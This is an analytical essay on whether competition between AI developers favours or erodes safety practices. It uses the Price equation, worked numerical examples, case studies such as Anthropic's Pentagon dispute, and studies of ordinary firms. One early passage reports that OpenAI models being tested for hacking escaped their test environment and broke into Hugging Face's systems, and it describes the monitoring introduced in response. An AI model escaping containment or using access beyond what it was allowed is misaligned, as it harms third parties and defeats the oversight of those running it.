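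The end of a team is also hard to interpret. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a later case, where OpenAI closed a team of seven that promoted the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. The team's growth factor was zero. But all seven moved to other teams, and if they took the work with them, the company may be doing as much of it as before. Counting teams would therefore show a loss even if the hours spent on the work had not fallen.

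In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July, models OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and code. Then early tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

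OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. As of August 19, its largest planned training run was still on hold, but it continued smaller runs to test the safeguards. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

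The pause came while some investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Revenue had risen 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. So commercial pressure doesn't always prevail inside a developer, at least just after a serious incident. Some online commenters suspected that a safety pause could also be an excuse to halt a training run that was going badly, and 刘 notes that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

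The effect on customers was probably small at first. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. A change in how a company divides its computing power can take months to reach the models people use.

### What safety costs a model or a team

The same episode produced a rare public estimate of how much computing power a safety practice uses. OpenAI's new system monitors models during training and evaluation and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimates that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks.

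The 20% figure applies to *inference*, the computing that a model does to produce its responses. Training also uses computing power to update the model, so monitoring adds less than 20% to a training run's total. If half of a run's computing power went on inference, monitoring would add about 10%, and on a fixed budget the run would have to be about 9% smaller.

The figure also doesn't measure how much safety practices reduce a model's abilities. A monitor that only observes a model doesn't change its abilities, but training a model to refuse dangerous requests might also make it worse at harmless ones. A developer could measure that loss by training two versions of the same model, one with the safety training and one without, and comparing them on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's reluctance to go back further than GG shows that a loss of ability can decide which model people get, but in that case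 the loss came from using an older model, not from making it safer.

Constantin reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the monitoring. Price therefore gives customers no reason to avoid the monitored models, but the computing power has to come from elsewhere in the company.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking power from customers reduces their service now but does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but makes customers wait longer for better service. The better source depends on how much customers stand to gain once the period of rapid progress ends. If they would gain a lot, a delay does more harm, and safety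 research should draw on customers' share. If they would gain less, it should draw on capability research as well.

In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements. A regulator sets the limits in the model, so the model describes what a lab could do under supervision, not what competition inside a lab would lead to. It is useful for the Price equation because it shows where safety work would put AI models at a disadvantage. Taking computing power from customers slows the growth of models already in use, and taking it from research holds back their successors.

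A practice lowers the within-developer term only if some of the developer's models carry it and others don't. According to 刘, OpenAI requires the new monitoring whenever models at or above the level of one called Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. The practice doesn't vary among those models, so it puts none of them at a disadvantage to another. Smaller models are exempt and could gain some advantage. If OpenAI extended the rule to every model, the practice would no longer lower the within-developer term, and any slowdown would affect OpenAI's growth relative to its rivals.

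## Selection between developers

When a developer applies a safety practice to all its models, customers who dislike the practice can't avoid it by choosing another of the developer's models, but they can switch to a rival. Customers who like it may switch from rivals. The between-developer term reflects the net result of these moves.

### How safety can affect a developer's growth

A good safety record can help one model or everything the developer sells. In the earlier example with developers A and B, growth followed the rule w = 1 + 0.6Z − 0.1z. Safety raised the growth of all of a developer's models, but the safe ones grew slightly less than the others. Suppose customers instead reward only the safe models, so that w = 1 + 0.5z. A still grows from 100 to 140 and B from 100 to 110, and the between-developer term is still 0.045. But the within-developer term changes from −0.016 to +0.08,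 because use now moves towards the safe models inside both developers. The total safe share rises to 60% instead of 52.3%.

We therefore can't infer from a safe developer's growth whether the practice is becoming less common inside companies. For that, we need to know who rewards safety, whether they reward the model or the company, and what they can observe, since nobody can deliberately reward a practice they can't see.

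| Influence on growth | Likely effect on a safer developer | Where the effect falls | What people can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' trust | Faster growth | Mostly the whole developer | Usage rules and published tests, but little internal practice |
| Government contracts | Either | One model, or the whole developer if an agency bars the company | Whatever the contract covers |
| Recruitment | Faster growth | The whole developer | Staff see practices from inside, and applicants hear about them |
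| Investment | Either | The whole developer | Whatever investors ask to see before paying |
| Lawsuits and insurance | Faster growth | The whole developer, which pays the bill | Courts and insurers can ask for records |
| Accidents | Faster growth | The faulty model, then its developer, sometimes the whole industry | The accident, but often not the practice behind it |
| Delay in release | Slower growth | The delayed model, or the whole developer if customers leave | The delay, but not always the reason |

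Most customers can't check whether a developer ran its tests well or whether anyone monitors its models during training. They have to rely on the company's reputation, which helps all of its models, including any it didn't test. But that reputation depends on appearing safe, so a company that publishes a lot but does little testing could benefit too.

Accidents can expose poor practices that customers couldn't see, but they are an unreliable guide to how careful a developer is, because a careless developer can go years without one and a careful developer can have one through bad luck. An accident at one company may also make people wary of AI in general. If that slows every developer's growth by the same amount, it adds nothing to the covariance, which depends on differences in growth.

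Lawsuits can make the responsible company pay for an accident. Even if a suit concerns a single product, the damages come out of money the developer could have spent on any of its models. Insurance spreads that cost over time, but it gives safer developers an advantage only if insurers can identify them and charge them less, instead of basing premiums on revenue alone.

Safety testing slows a developer's growth most directly by delaying releases. Suppose use of a developer's models would double over a year at a steady rate, but growth stops for three months while a new model is tested. Use then grows by a factor of about 1.68 instead of 2. If customers keep using the developer's older models and use of the new one catches up later, the loss is temporary. If they move to a rival and stay there, the delay has reduced the whole company's growth.

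### Where business customers and staff go

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 11% had switched to another provider, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had made no change. Menlo concluded that performance drove these moves more than price did.

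The firm benefits if buyers think well of Anthropic, although low switching rates don't obviously favour any one company. The age of the figures is a bigger limitation, since the AI market has changed a great deal since mid-2025. If the pattern still holds, most changes in business use are between models from the same developer, and a safety practice wins business from rivals mainly when it makes a model work better.

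Employees know more than customers about how a company treats safety, and some have changed employers over it. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, also moved to Anthropic that August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He left Anthropic about six months later.

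SignalFire, another venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That suggests Anthropic had an advantage in recruitment, but the figure covers engineers of all kinds, not only those who care about safety. Pay or shares in a fast-growing company could also explain the difference.

When a safety researcher changes companies, the old employer's models may also become less safe and the new employer's models safer. In the Price equation, those changes count as transmission, and only the extra growth a developer gets from hiring good people counts as selection between developers.

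### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Over a few days in February 2026, a government, consumers and investors all reacted to Anthropic's safety restrictions. According to a court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

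In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

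The government responded the next day. President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports. Hegseth also ordered companies working for the Pentagon, and their partners, to stop doing business with Anthropic. He allowed six months for another provider to take over its services.

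On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, using an authority the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the Pentagon contract at stake was worth $200 million. These measures affected Anthropic as a whole. Under Hegseth's order, even a contractor that used Claude only to write marketing copy would have had to stop, although the dispute was not about marketing.

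Many consumers reacted the other way. On February 28 Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal the day before, and some social media users were urging people to drop ChatGPT.

Sensor Tower (2026), a company that tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day. From February 28 to March 3, uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days.

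These percentages don't measure the share of its users that ChatGPT lost. If one user in a thousand normally uninstalls the app each day, tripling that rate for four days would remove an extra 0.8% of users. Downloads don't measure lasting use either, since many people who try an app soon stop using it. Sensor Tower's data are good evidence that consumers noticed the dispute and that some acted on it, but weak evidence of a lasting change in use.

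The evidence on business customers is mostly estimates and predictions. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that companies were putting "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic and that investors worried about further fallout. Fortune (2026) also reported that when Anthropic sued on March 9, it claimed that agencies were already cancelling contracts and that private contracts were in doubt, with hundreds of millions of dollars at risk in the near term. By September, the company estimated that it had lost billions of dollars in business.

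Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expected the loss to reach tens of billions over the coming years if the designation stood. Anthropic had a legal interest in stressing its losses, and none of these figures measures the change in business customers' use of Claude.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation Hegseth had made under another law. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

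In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because since 2018 it has reversed several similar rulings that favoured the government.

### Why the Pentagon case doesn't settle the sign

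Anthropic lost a contract and OpenAI won one, but the restrictions themselves may not explain the difference. Axios reported that the Pentagon agreed to red lines in OpenAI's contract that were similar to Anthropic's. If we score both developers only on whether they prohibit the two uses, their scores may be nearly the same, and there can be almost no selection on a trait that barely varies.

The companies differed more clearly in their relations with the government. Anthropic had publicly refused Hegseth's demand, and Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company." Lin concluded that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The appeals court rejected that explanation and thought it reasonable to exclude a supplier whose restrictions might cause military operations to fail. By the appeals court's reasoning, Anthropic lost the business because of its safety practice.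 Lin's conclusion implies that the cause was Anthropic's public position, so a developer with the same restrictions but better political relations might have lost nothing.

Different buyers can also value the same practice in opposite ways. The Pentagon saw the restrictions as a fault in the product, while some consumers saw them as a reason to download it. The overall sign of selection depends on how much each group uses AI and on whether we measure growth in users, messages or revenue. Counting only app users in March would have favoured Anthropic, and counting only federal contracts would have favoured OpenAI.

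Even full measurements of Anthropic and OpenAI would not show whether safety affects growth, because two developers that differ in both will almost always produce a positive or negative covariance, even if safety has no effect. The insiders who spoke to Axios also thought Claude was far better for warfare than any rival, so product quality may have kept customers who would otherwise have left.

### Worker safety and survival in Oregon

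Researchers can study far more companies in ordinary industries. In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020), Mark Pagell and colleagues followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014 to find out whether those that protect their workers last longer.

The measure of safety was *disabling claims*, which cover injuries that keep a worker off the job for at least three days or are likely to cause permanent disability. Counting only serious injuries reduced the risk that employers had failed to report them. An organisation counted as surviving if it continued to operate, even under a new owner.

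Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* reports that organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. Most of the team had expected safer organisations to survive longer because they would attract and keep better staff. The researchers tried to rule out other explanations by adjusting for industry, staff turnover, growth, output per worker and calendar time, in some cases using indirect measures.

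The effect was strongest among large, older organisations. Among organisations with more than 100 employees, those with claims survived better until the claims cost just over $9 million a quarter, which the researchers thought was unlikely. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims. High costs were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing organisations.

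In the Price equation, this is evidence of a negative covariance between safety and fitness across organisations. If an organisation's fitness is 1 when it survives a given period and 0 when it closes, and organisations with no claims score higher on safety, then safer organisations have lower average fitness. The equation weights groups by their starting size, and the effect was strongest among large organisations, so weighting by employees would probably make the covariance more negative.

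Survival is a crude proxy for growth, though, because an organisation that loses half its business still counts as surviving. Claims also measure injuries rather than practices, so a careful company in a dangerous trade can have more claims than a careless company that does office work.

The data didn't show why organisations with claims lasted longer. Rosbach (2020) suggests in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that small fines can be cheaper than safe workplaces. Successful companies may also have more injuries because they are busier, if the adjustments for growth and output didn't fully account for this. The study is strong evidence that the market did not generally reward safe employers in Oregon, but weaker evidence that neglecting safety itself helped companies survive.

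These results have mixed implications for leading AI developers. In Oregon, having claims was associated with a larger advantage for organisations with more than 100 employees, and leading developers are far larger than that. But many are also young and growing fast, and high injury costs did more harm to such organisations.

### Competition and cooperation at work

A second study of ordinary firms gives a more hopeful result. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (*Science Advances*, 2018), Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested the theory of *cultural group selection*. It holds that habits that help a group at some cost to the individual survive because groups that have them outcompete groups that don't.

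The researchers treated firms as the groups. They reasoned that if the theory is right, workers in more competitive industries should be more cooperative. They measured cooperativeness with a standard survey question about whether people can generally be trusted. Earlier laboratory work had linked answers to this question to people's own trustworthiness.

They began with 614 American workers in a 2004 survey. They measured competition in each worker's industry by the share of sales that did not go to the 50 largest firms. Where this share was 10 percentage points higher, workers were about 1.9 percentage points more likely to trust others, after adjusting for income, education and other personal characteristics. But this could be because trusting people choose more competitive industries.

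US states provided a better test when they lifted restrictions on banks at different times from the 1970s onwards. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust did not change for the first three years after a state let in banks from other states, then began to rise. The share of people who trusted others grew by an estimated average of 1.6 percentage points a year after a reform.

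The next sample was 6,447 German workers, surveyed five years apart. Their trust rose when they moved to more competitive industries and fell when they moved to less competitive ones. A rise of 0.1 on the competition index, which ran from 0 to 1, was associated with an increase in trust of about 4.5 percentage points. (The manuscript's text gives a slope a tenth as large, but the standard error and p-value fit the larger slope in its chart.) Higher pay doesn't explain the result, since workers who moved to more competitive industries earned no more.

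The researchers also ran an experiment at the Paris School of Economics. Each participant got 10 euros a round and could put some of it into a pool shared with a partner. The pool grew by half and the pair split it equally, so a participant got back 75 cents of each euro they put in. The experiment ran for 19 rounds, with new partners each round. About half the participants played a competitive version, in which a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

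In the ordinary game, the median contribution started at around 2 euros and fell below 1. In the competitive game it started below 5 euros, soon rose above 6 and stayed there until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of participants in the competitive game said people could be trusted, compared with 51% in the ordinary game.

Competition between groups made participants in the laboratory more cooperative. This change in individual behaviour would count as transmission in the Price equation, not selection between groups, because no pair grew or went out of business. High contributions from a previous rival raised trust as much as high contributions from a previous partner, so participants seem to have been learning what other people were like.

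The competitive rules also changed the cost of cooperating. If everyone else contributes all 10 euros, a player who does the same receives 15, while one who keeps the money has only 10, so contributing is better for the individual too. In the ordinary game, keeping the money always pays more.

In the University of British Columbia's *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers*, Francois attributes the workplace results to selection, saying that employers who can't get staff to cooperate are likely to lose out to those who can. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure whether firms with more cooperative staff grew faster. The German workers were the same people before and after their moves, so their change in trust is also transmission. Pagell and colleagues did compare the survival of safer and less safe organisations, so their study is more direct evidence on the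 between-group term.

The two studies also concern traits that benefit different people. When workers cooperate, they produce more, and their employer gets much of the benefit. An employer pays to prevent injuries, but much of the benefit goes to its workers. Competition can therefore favour cooperation and punish injury prevention, so the two studies' results need not conflict.

Some AI safety practices benefit customers, while others mostly protect people who aren't customers. A test that catches a model inventing facts improves the product, so customers have a reason to pay for the product even if they never learn about the test. Refusing to help someone build a weapon mostly protects other people, so the developer gains from it only if buyers care about those people, or if courts, insurers or regulators would make the company pay for the harm.

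The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 belongs partly to the second kind, because much of the direct harm fell on another company when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Judging by the Oregon study, competition alone would give a developer little reason to pay for such monitoring, but OpenAI chose to do so after the incident. Whether that choice slows its growth relative to its rivals depends partly on whether those rivals adopt similar monitoring.

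## How differences across developers set the balance

If OpenAI's rivals adopt similar monitoring, the companies will differ less in that practice, and selection between them will have less effect. The amount of variation between developers can determine whether average safety rises or falls, even if the costs and benefits of a practice stay the same.

### When a costly practice spreads

In the earlier example with developers A and B, each unit of use grew according to the rule w = 1 + 0.6Z − 0.1z. With letters in place of the numbers, the rule is:

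w = 1 + bZ − cz

The benefit, b, is the extra growth every unit gets if all of its developer's units are safe instead of none. The cost, c, is the growth a safe unit loses compared with an unsafe one at the same developer.

Each selection term is a slope times a variance. Units of the same developer share the same Z, so the slope of growth on safety among them is −c. Averaging the rule over a developer's units gives W = 1 + (b − c)Z, so the slope across developers is b − c. The two terms are therefore:

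between-developer term = (b − c) × variance between developers

within-developer term = −c × average variance within developers

The two variances add up to the total variance of the trait, V. The *between-developer share of variance*, F, is the fraction of V that lies between developers. It is 0 if all developers have the same average, and 1 if developers differ but the units inside each one are all alike. Adding the two terms gives:

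V × [(b − c)F − c(1 − F)] = V × (bF − c)

If no unit changes type, average safety rises when F is greater than c/b and falls when F is smaller.

In the example, c/b is 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. A began with 80% safe units and B with 20%, so F is 0.36, and average safety rose. If A instead begins with 60% and B with 40%, the growth rule is unchanged and half of all use is still safe at the start.

| | A 80% safe, B 20% | A 60% safe, B 40% |
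|---|---|---|
| F | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Between-developer term | +0.045 | +0.005 |
| Within-developer term | −0.016 | −0.024 |
| Sum | +0.029 | −0.019 |
| Total safe share after a year | 52.3% | 48.5% |

Average safety now falls. Each developer's safe share is 10 percentage points from the mean instead of 30, so the variance between them is only a ninth as large. The loss within each developer also grows, because a more even mix of safe and unsafe units has a higher variance. The two terms cancel when A starts with about 70% safe units and B with about 30%.

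The threshold also explains why the total safe share in the first version would stop rising in the eighth year. By then F would have fallen from 0.36 to 0.16, just below 1/6, as the safer developer's faster growth gradually reduced the variance that selection between developers depends on.

The threshold doesn't depend on how common the practice is overall. In *Why cultural distance can promote*, Beheim and Bell (2024) make this point about altruism, which is equally likely to evolve in two populations with the same F, even if a tenth of one and half of the other are altruists. The overall share does affect V, and therefore how fast the average changes.

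### The link to Hamilton's rule

The condition F > c/b is a version of *Hamilton's rule*, which W. D. Hamilton worked out before he knew of Price's equation. If an animal gives up c offspring so that a relative can have b more, the tendency to help spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related. Lehtonen shows that F takes the place of r when the groups don't overlap and the benefit depends on the average of the whole group.

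Relatedness in this general sense measures only how far units with a trait share their group with others that have it, so it can apply to AI models even though they have no relatives. In the first version of the example, a randomly chosen safe unit has an 80% chance of being at A and a 20% chance of being at B, so on average 68% of the units at its developer are safe. For a randomly chosen unsafe unit, the average is 32%. The difference, 0.36, is F.

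Safe units gain 0.6 × 0.36, or 0.216, from being at safer developers on average, and they lose 0.1 from the practice itself. They therefore outgrow unsafe units by 0.116. In the second version the two figures are 52% and 48%, so safe units gain only 0.024 and still lose 0.1. The benefit of a good reputation is as large as before, but unsafe units now get nearly as much of it as safe units do.

When an analyst estimates b and c for any past year by regression, the condition always agrees with the direction in which selection moved the average. Like the Price equation, the condition gives a forecast only with an added assumption, here that b and c will stay the same.

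Beheim and Bell also question the assumption that a trait's costs and benefits don't depend on how common it already is in a group. They show that when costs and benefits do depend on this, a higher F can either help or hinder a trait that benefits the group. For example, customers with sensitive work might want one heavily tested model from each developer and have little use for a second. The number of such models would then grow quickly at a developer that has few and slowly at one that has many. Concentrating them at one developer would raise F but could slow their overall growth, because they would compete for the same customers.

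Large differences between developers can help a safety practice spread more than the simple threshold implies if the practice works better when most of a company's models share it. For example, a common incident-reporting system might take much less work to add to a company's tenth model than to its first.

### Measured values of F

Nobody appears to have published F for a safety practice across AI developers, but researchers have measured it for other groups. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring nations to test whether selection between groups could act more strongly on culture than on genes. Their cultural data came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs.

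They wrote the threshold as a ratio. The gain in a group's growth from having more altruists, divided by the cost to each altruist, must exceed (1 − F)/F. In the notation above, this ratio is (b − c)/c, so the condition is the same one rearranged. Khan reports in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* that at the median values of F, the ratio had to exceed 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes. These correspond to F values of about 0.066 and 0.003.

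The ratio in the two-developer example is only 5. If AI developers differed no more than neighbouring nations typically differ in culture, a practice's benefit would have to be more than 15 times its cost for it to spread. The benefit in the example is only 6 times the cost, so the practice would lose ground.

The genetic result is less certain for the distant past. Bell and his colleagues acknowledged that modern nations may be a poor guide to the Pleistocene, when groups were much smaller and chance would have made them differ more. But they doubted that genetic F between neighbouring groups was as high as 0.076, the figure the economist Samuel Bowles used to argue for genetic group selection.

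F also depends on which groups the researchers choose. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, asked 759 people from four herding peoples in northern Kenya about 49 social norms. F ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples, and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people. A trait with a threshold of 1/6 could spread through competition between some pairs of these peoples, but not between clans. Similarly, a safety practice might have a high F across companies and a low F across product teams within one company.

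Handley and Mathew also tested whether F was related to cooperation. They described situations in which one person could help or harm a stranger and asked respondents what that person should do. The predicted chance that a respondent favoured cooperation fell by nearly half when F between the two people's groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15. They conclude that competition between culturally distinct groups favoured norms of helping one's own group.

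This is moderate evidence for the theory. The researchers observed each group only once, so they couldn't watch any norm spread. Groups that differed more also tended to live further apart (a correlation of 0.93), which makes it hard to separate the effects of culture and distance. However, distance had no significant effect in their model.

F can be high without a sharp boundary between groups. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, argue that culture can change gradually across a region, so that any two places far enough apart will look like separate groups. Something similar could happen with AI if larger models usually get more safety tests. A developer that sells mostly large models would then differ from one that sells mostly small ones, even if both had the same testing policy for models of any given size.

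### An example from California vineyards

The closest measurement in an ordinary industry comes from wine growing. Hillis, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework to the adoption of sustainable management*, calculated F for 44 environmental practices in three regions of California. They asked 822 growers and farm managers which practices they used, and separately asked 120 industry experts what each practice cost the grower and how much it benefited the public.

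Many of the practices varied little between regions. If they were costly to growers, they could spread through competition between regions only if the benefit to the region was far greater than the cost. A few varied enough between regions that a benefit only somewhat larger than the cost would be enough. Some practices paid for themselves, so growers had a reason to adopt them whatever other regions did.

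Hillis and colleagues couldn't tell which costly practices were above the threshold, because the experts had rated costs and benefits from 1 to 7, and ratios of such ratings aren't meaningful. They also had no data on how each practice spread over time. Their study shows how much selection between regions was possible, but not whether any took place.

One of their cases shows why a large difference between groups can mislead. Use of machines for harvesting and pruning varied a lot between regions, but mainly because Lodi's vineyards are flatter and larger and produce cheaper wine than Napa's. AI developers can also differ because they serve different markets. A company that sells to banks may keep detailed records of what its models do because banks require them, while a company with a free consumer app may face no such requirement.

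### What keeps developers different or makes them alike

A founder who cares strongly about safety can raise F by making the company less like its rivals and by making its own models more alike. Hillis and colleagues describe the same effect among winegrowers, where a few well-connected advisers pass recommendations to everyone in a region. If A required the practice for all of its units and B for none, F would be 1 and the within-developer term would be zero. The safe share of all use would still start at half, but it would reach 60% after a year instead of 52.3%.

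Hiring can widen the gap further if people who care about safety prefer the safer company and people who find its rules tiresome go elsewhere. Staff who change employers can also narrow the gap by bringing their old employer's methods, unless they adapt to the new company instead. Handley and Mathew note that migration steadily reduces genetic differences between groups, but cultural differences can survive because migrants may adopt the customs of the group they join. Similarly, a safety researcher who joins a company that does little monitoring may persuade it to do more, or may come to accept the lower standard.

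The engineers who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic could therefore have made the two companies either more or less alike, and we can't tell which from the number who moved.

Imitation usually makes groups more alike. Lodi's winegrowers' association created the first workbook for growers to assess their own environmental impact, and other regions modelled theirs on it. If less safe AI developers copy a practice from a safer one in the same way, average safety rises immediately, but the safer developer loses any advantage the practice gave it over its rivals.

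### A common minimum standard

Rules that apply to every developer have much the same effect as imitation. Suppose six leading developers agreed to hire outside auditors. A score that records only whether a company has an auditor would then be the same for all six, so selection among them couldn't act on it. Selection could still act on differences between these six and developers outside the agreement.

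A minimum standard can be worth having even if it leaves smaller differences between developers for selection to act on. In the first version of the example, suppose a regulator requires at the start of the year that at least 60% of each developer's units be safe. B must raise its safe share from 20% to 60%, which immediately lifts the average from 50% to 70%. But F drops from 0.36 to about 0.05, below the threshold of 1/6, so selection lowers the average to 68.9% over the year.

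Without the rule, selection would have raised average safety to only 52.3%, and the average would have peaked at 62% in the eighth year. With the rule, the average would keep falling slowly as A's own safe share declined, but it couldn't go below 60% while the regulator enforced the minimum.

Companies that agreed to hire auditors could also still differ in important ways. One could give its auditors full access to its training records while another showed them only a summary. If the auditors published what they found, customers and insurers could compare companies on practices they couldn't observe before. That would raise b for those practices, so a common rule on auditing could strengthen selection on other safety practices while ending it on auditing itself.

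### Why large developers matter most

F has to weight each developer by its share of use at the start, as the rest of the equation does. Without these weights, small companies with unusual policies can make the industry look far more varied than it is for most users.

Suppose there are nine developers. The two largest each have 45% of use, and their safe shares are 55% and 45%. The other seven split the remaining 10% of use equally. Three of them apply the practice to all of their units, three to none, and one to half. F is 0.67 if we count every developer equally and 0.09 if we weight them by use.

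With the same growth rule as before, the total safe share falls by 0.9 percentage points in a year. We would expect it to rise by 6 points if we relied on the unweighted figure, which is far above the threshold of 1/6. The share falls because most use is at the two large companies, which hardly differ, and both are losing safe use to their own unsafe models.

A merger can change F in the same way. If a large company buys a small one with much stricter practices and leaves those practices alone, the models people use are as safe as before, but some of the variation that was between developers is now within one.

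### Chance when developers are few

Chance can make developers differ even if none of them has a distinctive policy. Lehtonen points out that relatedness measured over a whole group of n members is at least 1/n, even if the members are unrelated, because each member counts towards its own group's average. If five developers have four equally used models each, and chance alone decides which of the 20 are safe, F will average about 0.21, above the threshold in our example.

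With so few models, a practice can increase the growth of the model that adopts it. Making one of a developer's four models safe raises Z by 0.25, so all four grow by an extra 0.15. The safe model loses 0.1 of this and still grows 0.05 more than it would have without the practice. The practice is still costly in the sense used here, because the safe model grows less than the developer's other models, but a developer that wants all of its models to grow has a good reason to adopt it.

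Chance also affects growth. A rival's outage or a well-timed launch can move a lot of use from one company to another, regardless of safety. Suppose bad luck lowers A's growth by 0.1 in the first version of the example, and good luck raises B's by the same amount. The between-developer term falls from 0.045 to 0.015, slightly less than the loss of 0.016 within developers, so average safety no longer rises. In the second version, the same luck changes the between-developer term from +0.005 to −0.005.

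Luck tends to average out over thousands of companies, as in the Oregon study of worker safety, but not over a handful. If safety and growth were unrelated and each followed a bell curve, five equally weighted developers would still show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about 39% of the time. With nine developers this would happen about 17% of the time, and with 100 almost never. Luck matters even more when two companies account for most of the use, because the weighted result then depends mainly on those two.

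The covariance is still correct as a record of the past. As Lehtonen notes, Price meant the terms to describe a whole population, not to estimate something from a sample. But according to Clarke, explaining a trait's spread by its covariance with fitness assumes, among other things, that there are no chance effects. Because there are only a few AI developers, one year's between-developer term is weak evidence about whether safer companies will grow faster the next year.

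## Changes that are not selection: revised policies, copying, entry and exit

Average safety can change even when no model or developer grows faster than another. The transmission term covers such changes in existing models, but the arrival of new developers requires a separate term.

### When a developer rewrites its policy

Suppose developer A has 40% of use and a safety score of 8, while B has 60% and a score of 5, so the average is 6.2. Over a year, use of every model grows by half. A also drops a safety requirement, which lowers the score of each of its models to 6. The average falls to 5.4.

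Both selection terms are zero because every model grew at the same rate. The transmission term is 0.4 × 1.5 × (−2), or −1.2, and dividing by the mean growth of 1.5 gives the fall of 0.8.

A policy revision can change the average much faster than customers switching providers can. It takes effect on a single day and may cover every model a company sells, while few of the business buyers in Menlo Ventures' survey had changed provider within a year.

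In practice, outsiders often have just one score for each developer. Suppose a developer's score falls from 6 to 5, and it began the year with two equally used models that scored 8 and 4. At least three different histories fit:

| What happened | Effect of selection among its models | Effect of changes to the models |
|---|---|---|
| The safer model's share of use fell from a half to a quarter | −1 | 0 |
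| Both models lost a point | 0 | −1 |
| All use moved to the less safe model, which gained a point | −2 | +1 |

If we apply the simple equation to developers, all three histories appear in the same term, E(W × change in Z). To distinguish them, we need the use and score of each model at both dates. In the last history, the company improved the one model that people still use, yet its published score is the same as that of a company that relaxed its rules.

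### The retreat from promises to pause

Promises to pause are the clearest recent example of revised policies. Several developers once promised to pause work if they couldn't make a more powerful model safe, whatever their rivals did.

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the protections required at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: in that situation, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

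Anthropic replaced this policy on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped the pledge in favour of more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

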